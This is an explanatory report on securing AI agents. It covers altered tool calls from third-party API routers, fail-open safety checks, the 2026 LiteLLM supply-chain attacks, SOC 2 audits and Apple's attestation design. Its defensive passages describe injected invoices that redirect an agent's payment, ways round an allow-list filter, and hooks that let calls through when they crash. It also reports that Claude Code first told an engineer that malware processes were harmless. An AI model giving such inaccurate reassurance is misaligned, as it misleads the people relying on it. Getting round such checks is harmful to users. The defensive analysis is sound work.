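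*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that the router counts don't show what happens to an agent that receives an altered reply. In laboratory tests on four agent frameworks, including Codex and Claude Code, nearly every altered call arrived in a form the agent would accept. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped those calls.

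### What signed replies would prove

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their replies. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the model stopped and a random number chosen by the customer. The harness would check the signature before running anything. If a gateway changed account A to account B in the arguments, the check would fail. The random number would prevent the gateway from reusing an old reply. At the time of writing, the researchers knew of no major provider that offered this.

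Signing would solve the problem of altered tool calls fairly completely, and it would also stop a reseller from passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. It would leave other problems in place:

- The gateway could still read and keep every secret in the request.
- A gateway could add its own instructions to the *request*. The provider would then sign a genuine reply to a prompt the developer never wrote, unless the signature also covered the prompt.
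- A provider that quietly served a quantized model could sign its replies too.
- If an injected invoice fooled the model, the signature on the bad payment would be valid.

Gateways would also have to give up some useful features. Converting a reply from one company's format to another's changes the signed text, and a stored reply reused to save money cannot match each customer's random number.

Xie and colleagues instead built a gateway that handles readable text only inside a protected area of the processor. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks which program is running there, a step called hardware attestation. The design needs no help from the model provider and added about six milliseconds per request. It also protects the secrets in the request, which signing cannot do. The developer still has to trust the chip and the model provider.

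Until providers or gateways adopt something like this, developers must rely on their own checks. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocks downloads from unlisted websites and installs of unlisted packages. It stopped every simulated attack and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew how the filter worked got past it every time, for example by placing the malicious file on a permitted site. A payment system's rule against unknown payees is harder to bypass, because it rejects account B whether the change came from the gateway, an injected invoice or a mistake by the model.

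A developer can also run its own gateway. This removes the outside operator, but the developer must still trust the gateway's software, as the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 showed.

### The same model from different sellers

Large cloud companies also resell models, openly and under contract. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. If each seller runs the model faithfully, Claude keeps whatever resistance to prompt injection it learned in training. Filters and monitoring are separate from the model, and a developer can't assume that they are the same at every seller.

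Added safeguards made a large difference in tests of the Opus 4.8 browser agent. A developer who builds a browser agent on Opus 4.8 through a cloud company or Anthropic's plain API needs to find out which of those safeguards are included before relying on the 0.5% success rate. This matters especially on Bedrock, where AWS leaves customers to prevent injection themselves.

The same model may behave differently on different clouds. In the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure endpoints passed every test, while Amazon's endpoints for Llama 3.1 failed every one. Those results are too old to rank the two companies today, but they are a good reason to repeat an agent's safety tests after moving it to another cloud. Clouds also differed in what they let customers inspect. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that Google's Vertex AI could return log probabilities for the top five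 candidate tokens at each step, while Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

### When a safety check does not answer

Many safety checks are remote services too. Before the invoice agent pays, its harness might send the proposed payment to another company's filter and wait two seconds for a verdict. If none arrives, a check that *fails open* lets the payment through, and one that *fails closed* blocks it.

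An agent that fails open keeps working when its filter doesn't respond, but its payments go unchecked. A filter that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so an agent that makes one payment a minute would send about 43 unchecked payments. If a very long invoice makes the filter slow enough to miss its deadline, an attacker can also choose which payment goes unchecked, without waiting for an outage.

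Developers can attach a script, called a hook, to Claude Code to inspect each tool call before it runs, but they may not realise that this check fails open. Crosley notes that the hook must explicitly refuse a call to block it. If the script crashes or takes too long, the call moves on to the normal permission step, and in a session without human approval it runs. A mistyped file path can disable the check without warning.

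Gateways can also fail open in a less obvious way, because many switch to a fallback model when the first choice is unavailable. The agent keeps running, but the new model may be easier to fool, or its endpoint may lack the same filters. The developer may see only a different name in a log.

The right choice depends on the action. If the agent is only reading another invoice, letting it continue and logging the missed check may do little harm. Payments and changes to bank details should fail closed, with a person available to approve urgent ones. Developers can test this by blocking the filter's address and asking the agent to pay one cent to an account they own; if the money arrives, the check fails open.

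## The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that developers can run themselves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole keys and passwords from the machines that ran them. The attackers probably got access through a security scanner that the LiteLLM project ran on its own code.

Developers use LiteLLM either as a library, which lets a program call models from different companies with the same commands, or as a gateway, a separate service that several agents can share. LiteLLM says it connects to more than 100 models, according to TechInformed.

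LiteLLM needs a key for each company whose models it calls. If the invoice agent reads invoices with a Google model, checks sums with an OpenAI model and falls back on Claude when either is down, one LiteLLM installation holds the keys to all three accounts, and an attacker who breaks into it can steal them all.

### From a scanner to the package index

Trivy, a tool maintained by Aqua Security, scans software for security flaws. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious release of it. Build systems use version tags to identify which copy of the code to fetch, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers pointed existing Trivy tags at the malicious release. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) counts 75 redirected tags out of 76 on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. A project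 that requested an old version could therefore have received the malware.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests code and publishes releases. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses in that pipeline. The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also read the token for uploading to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry for Python software.

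The pipeline ran on CircleCI's service. CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026) told customers who used LiteLLM to replace their credentials and said the incident was unrelated to CircleCI's own product. LiteLLM's account does not contradict this claim.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed the release pipeline and did not change the source code on GitHub. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that also reached a scanner from the security company Checkmarx and, three days after LiteLLM, the telnyx package. Attackers can use credentials stolen from one project to gain access to another.

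The table shows how little of this chain the developer of an agent could see.

| Link | What the agent's developer could have checked | What it had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Public warnings after 19 March | That Aqua Security controlled its own accounts and tags |
| LiteLLM's pipeline | Build instructions, as far as LiteLLM published them | That a scanner could not read the publishing token |
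| The release on PyPI | Whether GitHub had a matching release; whether the package matched the source | That whoever held the token was entitled to use it |
| Packages that include LiteLLM | The full list of what an installation brings in | That the packages' authors had limited the permitted versions |

The check in the third row was the most likely to catch the attack, because neither version had a matching release on GitHub. But few developers would make that comparison by hand for every package. LiteLLM also advertised audit reports, but these could not have shown whether a particular release was free of malicious code.

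### What the malware took and how an engineer found it

Both versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, server access keys, and any secrets in the program's settings, where developers often put model API keys. They sent what they found to the attackers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, adds that the malware also tried to read AWS Secrets Manager and install a lasting backdoor.

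According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, so it did not affect people who used only the library. In version 1.82.8, the code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM.

A bug in version 1.82.8 exposed the attack. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI research company FutureSearch, found his laptop frozen by about 11,000 copies of one process. A plugin in his code editor had fetched LiteLLM as a dependency, a package that another package needs. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his conversation with Claude Code, which at first told him that the processes were harmless and probably its own. He kept asking, and with Claude's help found the malware about half an hour into the investigation.

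FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion where developers looked for confirmation, and that the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled that account too.

### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for "about 40 minutes". FutureSearch's analysis puts it at 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads. Both durations are too short, because McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of the malware from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload.

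PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, so the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its time for the first report matches McMahon's email, so its figure is the better one. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) also says "at least two hours". A developer who relied on the 40-minute figure would have judged a machine safe even if it had installed LiteLLM at noon. However, LiteLLM did advise anyone who had installed it before 16:00 to check.

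PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week. At PyPI's average of about 1,700 a minute, it would get roughly 258,000 in a 152-minute window. The malicious versions made up about 46% of that expected total, so nearly half of all installations were taking whatever version was newest. The number of victims is unknown and probably much lower than 119,000, because one automated build system can download the same package many times a day.

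### Mercor and its customers

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, was the first organisation to officially confirm a breach. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands" of companies affected, which is plausible given the number of downloads, though it had no obvious way to count the others.

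Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers and mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of secret projects. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and posted samples. Data Phoenix reports that Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, would not say what data the intruders had accessed or whether Lapsus$'s claims were connected to LiteLLM. According to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), Meta stopped working with Mercor.

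The breach may also have helped unauthorised users reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back because of its ability to find unknown software flaws. The users reportedly gained access in April 2026 through a vendor's environment. Halborn (2026), a security company, says that data from the Mercor breach revealed how Anthropic names its tools, and that the users worked out from this how to reach the model. Knowing a name should not be enough to access a restricted model, so they presumably had some working access already. If Halborn is right, Anthropic was exposed through a chain of three suppliers, since it used Mercor, which used LiteLLM, which used the Trivy scanner.

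### Pinned versions and file hashes

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. On 24 March, a developer who pinned LiteLLM to 1.80.0 got that version, but one who asked for "1.80 or later" got the malware, because installers normally pick the newest version that fits. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. On McMahon's laptop, a company project was safe because it accepted only versions below 1.77.3, but the plugin allowed 1.82.8. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, used pinned packages, and its users were unaffected.

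PyPI recommends pinning build tools to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. Pinning Trivy to a tag would not have been enough, because the attackers had moved the tags.

Staying on an old version has its own risks. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier. It later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys. Anyone who pinned 1.82.6 and didn't later upgrade was still running a vulnerable gateway.

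With a cooldown, the installer ignores any version published within a set period, such as the last three days, which gives others time to find malware. This would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions. A cooldown can also delay urgent fixes, so developers need a separate way to let those through. Someone also has to report the malware to the registry. Sonatype says its automated tools blocked the malicious versions within seconds, but PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload.

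Lock files strengthen pinning by recording a hash of each package, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. If the attackers had replaced 1.82.6 with an altered copy, an installer that checked the old hash would have refused it. But they published new versions, so a developer who created a lock file at noon that day would have recorded a malicious version and its hash. A matching hash doesn't show that a file is safe. StepSecurity found that the package's own inventory in 1.82.8 listed the harmful file with a correct hash.

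Hashes are more useful when someone has first compared the package with its source. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the code on GitHub and published the hashes of those that matched.

### Signed build records and short-lived credentials

A PyPI attestation is a signed record of which project and which automated process produced a package. Someone published the malicious March versions with a stolen token, outside LiteLLM's automated release process, so they could not have carried a genuine attestation from that process. A developer who refused packages without attestations would have avoided them, but would probably have had to refuse every other LiteLLM release in March too, because LiteLLM adopted PyPI's attestation system only after the attack.

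The same system, called Trusted Publishing, also replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived credentials, which PyPI issues when an approved build process is ready to publish. A scanner that ran before then would have found no publishing token to steal. To use Trusted Publishing, LiteLLM would have had to move its publishing step off CircleCI, which PyPI did not list as a supported service.

Trusted Publishing, which FutureSearch says would have prevented the attack, would certainly have blocked the route the attackers took. But if the scanner had still shared an environment with the publishing step, the malware might have waited for the temporary credential or altered the package before the pipeline signed it. Short-lived credentials therefore need to be combined with separate environments, and LiteLLM planned both.

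### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM's new defences failed on 21 October 2026, when its official pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. LiteLLM removed the file but never cancelled the key.

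An attacker used the key on 10 October and found a GitHub token on the platform. The agents needed the token to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to it. Anthropic had moved tokens out of its own agents' reach to avoid this kind of loss. The attacker used the owner's access to steal tokens from two engineers and redirect the release process to malicious code.

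A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases, letting one engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. One intrusion supplied both of the seemingly independent approvals, which makes this a common-cause failure. Wang concedes that the owner's token could have been used to remove the stricter rule anyway.

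LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. Short-lived credentials did not help because the pipeline was authorized to request them, and signing did not help because the signature correctly showed that the release came from that pipeline.

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version | Worked | Worked |
| Three-day cooldown | Would have worked | Would have worked |
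| Hash of the new release | No protection | No protection |
| Requiring a signed build record | Would have worked, if LiteLLM had issued them | No protection |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have blocked the stolen token | No protection |

The pipeline also put the malware in the container image, which had been safe in March. The malicious package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters, and the images stayed up for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October.

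Pinning and cooldowns worked both times because they don't depend on the publisher's security. Egress rules don't either. A gateway needs to contact model providers and little else, so a rule that permitted only their addresses would have blocked the domains that received the March malware's data. Laptops and build machines are harder to restrict because they contact so many sites.

Removing a malicious release doesn't cancel the keys it has already stolen. In October, someone was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. A developer with LiteLLM installed would have had to act faster than that to learn of the attack, work out which keys the machine could reach, and cancel them all.

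## What SOC 2 reports attest, and the Delve dispute

Around the time of the March attack, LiteLLM's website said the company was certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, TechInformed reported. Many companies that run sandboxes, gateways and hosted browsers offer similar reports or certificates to customers, who can rarely inspect the systems themselves. These documents differ in who signs them and what the signer checked, and most involve no test of how an AI agent behaves.

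### What each document covers

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the procedures and technical measures it uses to protect customers' data and keep its service running. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards, and US state law requires a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to do the work. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says the level of assurance is comparable to that of a financial audit, but stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. Companies choose different scopes, so readers can learn little from a website badge about what the accountant examined.

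For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the company had designed its controls suitably on a single date. The company could have written a good rule about cancelling old keys just the day before, and might never follow it. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the tests and their results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The length of that period varies. The Type 2 report of OneTrust (2025), a software company, covers twelve months, while that of Windsor Group AG (2026), which runs a data service, covers three months, from 20 February to 20 May 2026.

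The table compares SOC 2 with four other standards that a provider might cite.

| Document | Who sets the standard; who examines | What they examine | Period | Tests of an agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | AICPA; a licensed CPA | Design of the company's controls | One date | None required |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | AICPA; a licensed CPA | Design and operation of those controls | Often 3 to 12 months | None required |
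| ISO 27001 | The standards bodies ISO and IEC; a certification body | How the company manages information security | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | None required |
| ISO 42001 | ISO and IEC; a certification body | How the company manages its AI systems | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | The company's own testing process, not the agent |
| FedRAMP | US government; usually an independent assessor | Security of a cloud service that federal agencies use | Continuing checks after approval | None required |
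| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company; an outside auditor | Security, safety and reliability of an AI agent | One-year certificate, with tests every three months | Yes, by outside testers |

An ISO 27001 certificate usually gives a customer less information than a SOC 2 report, because it doesn't include the auditor's tests and results. ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI. State of AI, an anonymous reference site, counts 38 AI-specific controls in the standard. An auditor might ask for proof that the company assesses the risks of its models, but would not test whether the models can be manipulated. FedRAMP assessors do look for ways to break into a cloud service. Their findings are useful evidence about the infrastructure, but a prompt injection can succeed without a break-in.

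AIUC-1, a 2025 standard, comes closest to what an agent's developer needs. Its testers try prompt injections and check whether the agent makes tool calls it shouldn't. But the results apply only to the agent as tested, and a gateway could later switch it to a weaker model. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for agents. This gives it a reason to want accurate tests, since insurers pay for failures, but also a reason to certify many customers.

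SOC 2 has no such tests because its criteria are older than today's agents. The current version dates from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. According to State of AI, none of the criteria mentions AI. A company may still list injection testing among its own controls, but the accountant would then check that the company ran the tests on schedule, not that the agent resisted the attacks.

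### How to read a SOC 2 report

Carbone's *SOC 2 Report Explained* lists five sections in a report: the auditor's opinion, a statement by the company's management, a description of the system, the controls with their test results, and other information. Carbone considers the opinion the most important. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends the system description to anyone who reads only one section, because it sets out what the auditor examined. SANS's advice is better for developers, because they may be using a product that the auditor never examined. For example, State of AI lists Claude's APIs and web apps in the scope of Anthropic's report. A developer who uses Anthropic's hosted agents would need to check that the description includes them.

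The developer should then check which criteria the company chose. The AICPA has five: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers only security. OneTrust's report covers security, availability and confidentiality. Neither includes processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. For a gateway, this criterion is the most relevant to the risk that someone alters a tool call, but a gateway company can leave it out and still get a clean report.

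The company writes its own controls within the chosen criteria, and the auditor judges whether they give reasonable assurance that the company kept its commitments to customers. If the company never promised to limit outbound traffic from its sandboxes, an auditor could find that it met every commitment even though the sandboxes could send data anywhere.

A clean, or "unqualified", opinion can come with exceptions, which are cases where a control failed a test. Carbone explains that this can happen if the exceptions were not serious enough, alone or together. Exceptions usually appear in the report's fourth section, often with a response from management, according to *How To Review Your Vendor’s System and Organization Controls (SOC) Report*, a guide from the accounting firm Warren Averett. An exception the auditor considered minor may still be very important to a particular customer.

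Auditors often test samples, so a report with no exceptions doesn't prove that a control always worked. If a company closes accounts late for 5% of departing employees and the auditor checks 25 departures at random, the chance of finding no late closures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

The opinion also depends on what customers and suppliers do. Windsor Group AG's chief executive states that the company's controls were effective, provided that the controls it assumed its customers and suppliers had were also working. The controls expected of customers are called complementary user entity controls. For an agent platform, these might include keeping the application key outside the sandbox and giving the agent a role with few permissions. A customer that ignores these controls may be relying on an opinion whose conditions it doesn't meet.

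A SOC 2 examination can leave out a company's suppliers. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that with the carve-out method, the company describes what a supplier does and which controls it expects the supplier to have, but the examination doesn't cover the supplier's work. The alternative, the inclusive method, covers the supplier too. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* describes carve-outs as by far the more common choice, because the supplier doesn't have to cooperate. It adds that they shift responsibility to the customer, who has to find out whether anyone has checked the supplier.

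The customer can often find out from the supplier's own report. Bajwa, a security assurance manager at AWS, points customers to AWS's SOC reports and to a list of the services they cover. A company that uses a carve-out still has some responsibility for managing its suppliers. AICPA (2023) guidance covers what auditors should do when a company manages its suppliers poorly, and they can report this under SOC 2 criterion CC9.2.

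### A clean report that leaves out egress

Penbox, an invented company, rents sandboxes to agent developers and runs those sandboxes on a large cloud host's machines. Its Type 2 report covers January to June 2026 and only the security criterion, and the auditor's opinion is clean. The developer of the invoice agent reads the report in November.

The auditor tested 60 controls. Engineers reviewed each other's code, and every sandbox ran in its own microVM. Two of 25 former employees kept their accounts for a week too long, and Penbox's management replied that it had automated account removal. The report excludes the cloud host's controls. Its control on firewall rules covers Penbox's internal network, not the addresses that customers' code can contact.

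| What the developer wants to know | What the report shows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can former staff get in? | Penbox closed 23 of 25 sampled accounts on time | Evidence that the automated process works |
| Can other tenants read the invoices? | Each sandbox had its own microVM | Evidence about the host's hardware and the software it manages |
| Can injected code send the invoices away? | Nothing | The egress rules and a test of them |
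| Are the controls still working in November? | Nothing after 30 June | The next report, or a statement from Penbox |

Suppose injected code sends the invoices to a stranger's server, using only the network access that Penbox allows. Penbox's controls all worked and its auditor made no mistake, but the developer had no assurance about the one safeguard that would have stopped the transfer.

The gap at the cloud host is easier to close, because the developer can ask for the host's report. But if that report covers the host only through March, it leaves out the last three months of Penbox's period. It may also exclude the type of machine that Penbox rents.

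Penbox could add a control that blocks outbound traffic by default, but the control's value would depend on how the auditor tested it. An auditor might inspect the settings of 25 sandboxes and try to open a web page from one of them. Amazon's Sandbox mode would probably have passed that test in 2025, even though it still allowed DNS lookups.

### What DeepDelver alleged and how Delve replied

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other examinations. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In *Delve* (March 2026), an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of selling the appearance of security. The writer claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have investigated Delve with people from several others.

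DeepDelver made these main allegations:

- Delve gave customers false evidence to adopt, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened.
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and the resulting reports were identical from one client to the next.
- Audit firms approved the reports without real scrutiny. More than 99% of clients in the previous six months had used one of two firms.
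- Delve's trust pages, which customers publish to show how secure they are, listed measures that nobody had put in place. The writer's company could publish one before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, though the company had only run an automated scan.

The article links to a leaked spreadsheet and a folder of audit reports, so others can check some of its claims. The writer's account of using Delve is harder to check because the writer is anonymous. The writer admits that their company, a Delve customer, adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. This embarrassing admission makes the account a little more believable.

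Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. According to TechInformed, Delve says that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that Delve described the allegedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. On 24 March, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Accorp, one of the two audit firms, denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business blog Development Corporate.

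The main allegation against Delve is that auditors signed conclusions it had already written. Delve is right that a software company can't give its customers a SOC 2 opinion, but this doesn't answer the allegation. Both sides agree that Delve supplied documents for customers to adapt. There is nothing wrong with that in itself, for example when the document is a template with blanks for the date and decisions of a board meeting. But minutes with the discussion already filled in become false evidence when a company that held no meeting adopts them.

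The opinions in METR's and OneTrust's reports share long passages almost word for word, which is appropriate because auditors follow a standard form. But examinations with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards, as Tim Kindem, the AICPA's technical director for peer review, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A fair test of DeepDelver's claim that the reports were identical would compare those parts of the leaked reports and ignore the standard wording.

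According to the writer, Delve's salespeople started at $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an article on auditors' ethics, warns that an auditor's independence may suffer if a software vendor sells the examination in a package and effectively sets the fee. It raises similar concerns about auditors who get many of their clients from one vendor. A low package price is a good reason to ask who set the auditor's fee, but it doesn't show that the auditor did no work.

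### What has followed

No court or regulator appears to have made a public finding on the allegations against Delve as of early December 2026. A notice on the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page, still there on 3 December, says the institute is "looking into" anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The AICPA can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state boards, but Delve is not an accounting firm, so even a finding against the auditors might not resolve the allegations against Delve itself.

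The AICPA has also changed its peer review process, in which accountants inspect samples of other firms' work. In May 2026 it told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal copied work. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may now compare several examinations, often about five, from different partners. AICPA staff also planned to contact the reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work, starting in June. These checks apply to the whole profession and are not evidence about Delve.

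Some auditors had complained about template reports before DeepDelver published. In the February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. O'Brien did not name a vendor, and Schellman competes with the firms that sell cheap reports, but the account suggests that the problem is wider than one company.

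Other companies have acted without waiting for a finding. The Tech reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits with help from Vanta, a rival of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. The announcement did not mention Delve, but TechCrunch had reported four days earlier that Delve handled LiteLLM's previous certifications. Both companies may have acted as much out of concern for their reputations as because of the evidence.

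The dispute has also come up in lawsuits over the breach at Mercor, the recruitment company hit by the LiteLLM malware. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a class action that connects Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve. The complaint contains unproven allegations, so it doesn't confirm DeepDelver's account, even where it repeats it.

### A false report and an incomplete one

If DeepDelver is right, customers received false reports, whereas Penbox's customers received a true report that didn't cover their main risk. Either problem could leave a developer with a leak it thought it had guarded against, but the developer would need different checks for each.

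To catch a false report, the developer has to investigate the auditor. State boards of accountancy keep records of licences, and a firm can show the results of its last peer review. The Journal of Accountancy's February article suggests asking about the firm's size and capacity, since a handful of accountants can't properly examine thousands of companies a year. The report itself may also contain warning signs. If the auditor mostly asked employees whether a control worked and accepted their answers, the report isn't strong evidence that it did. Another warning sign is a description that would fit any software company.

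None of this would have helped Penbox's customer, because Penbox's auditor was competent and honest. The customer needed to compare the listed controls with its own concerns and ask about any they didn't cover. Pawlicki agrees that most SOC reports are done the right way, but gives no figures. If that is correct, developers will encounter incomplete reports much more often than false ones, and a campaign against bad auditors will help them little.

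LiteLLM's case could involve both problems. Nobody has established that its reports were false, or that a better audit would have prevented the March attack. The SOC 2 criteria don't specifically require a company to pin the version of its security scanner. A careful auditor might have questioned the long-lived publishing credentials, but only if the release process was in scope. By October LiteLLM had announced its break with its old certifications, but attackers still got in with a key that nobody had cancelled. An auditor who sampled exposed keys could easily have missed that one.

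### The case for audits

The strongest argument for audits is that auditors can check things customers can't, such as whether Penbox closes former employees' accounts, who can change the production system, and how Penbox configures every tenant's sandbox. One examination can also serve hundreds of customers, most of whom couldn't afford to send their own inspectors.

Preparing for an audit can also improve security, because the company has to describe its system, put someone in charge of each control and keep records that it might otherwise neglect. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, argues that companies that care about their customers' data treat adverse findings as a chance to improve. A company loses the benefit of preparing if it buys ready-made policies and signs them without reading them. Pawlicki sees no value in a fabricated report that someone approves without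 doing the work.

Linton and Pawlicki have an interest here, since the AICPA represents the accountants who sell these examinations. Their warnings about cheap competitors would help those accountants' business even if the cheap reports were sound. Neither offers figures showing that audited companies suffer fewer breaches, and such figures would be hard to interpret. Companies that pay for audits tend to be larger and to sell to demanding customers, so they may spend more on security, but they may also attract more attackers and notice more of their breaches. To isolate the audit's effect, researchers would need something like a group of similar companies, some of which had to get an audit for reasons unrelated to their security.

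Even an excellent audit covers only a past period. A report on January to June can't show which software Penbox is running in November, though hardware attestation can on systems built for it. Audits are better suited to checking practices that change slowly, such as code review and incident response.

A developer who finds a gap can also ask the provider to address it in the next examination. Penbox could promise in its contracts to block outbound traffic by default, list that as a control, and have the auditor send test traffic to a server outside the sandbox. The developer should ask for this before signing, because Penbox may agree in order to win the sale.

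## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders check its software

Hardware attestation can show Penbox's customers which software its sandboxes are running now. A chip in the machine signs a statement about the software the machine has loaded, and the customer checks that statement before sending any data. Apple built Private Cloud Compute around this check. The service handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, and Apple publishes its software so that outsiders can examine it.

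### How a phone decides which servers to trust

An AI model has to read a request in order to answer it, so Apple could not keep requests encrypted from its own servers, as it does with iMessage. A company can promise not to log what its servers read, but as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, outsiders generally can't verify the promise, and a later version of the software might start logging by accident. Apple's design, announced in 2024, replaces the promise with a check:

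1. As a server starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash changes whenever the software does, so the hashes together, called the measurement, identify exactly what is running.
2. The Secure Enclave, a protected part of the server's chip, signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
3. The phone checks the signature with the matching public key, checks the server's certificate, then looks for the measurement in a public log of software releases. Apple can add to this log, but it can't remove an entry without detection.
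4. If the measurement is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. If no server passes, the phone sends nothing.

Unlike an ordinary gateway, the equipment between the phone and the server can't decrypt the request it carries.

The check would be of little use if a server could load different software afterwards. Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance, and they can't load more while running. They also have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and give it commands.

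Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so phones can accept a release that no outsider has examined yet. But Apple could not hide a bad release permanently, because the log entry would remain and researchers would notice if Apple never published the software.

### Apple's guarantees and what researchers can inspect

Apple set five requirements for the system:

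- The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- Technical measures enforce the guarantees, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- Nobody has special access that bypasses the protections, including Apple's own staff during an outage.
- An attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system.
- Researchers can verify the guarantees and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

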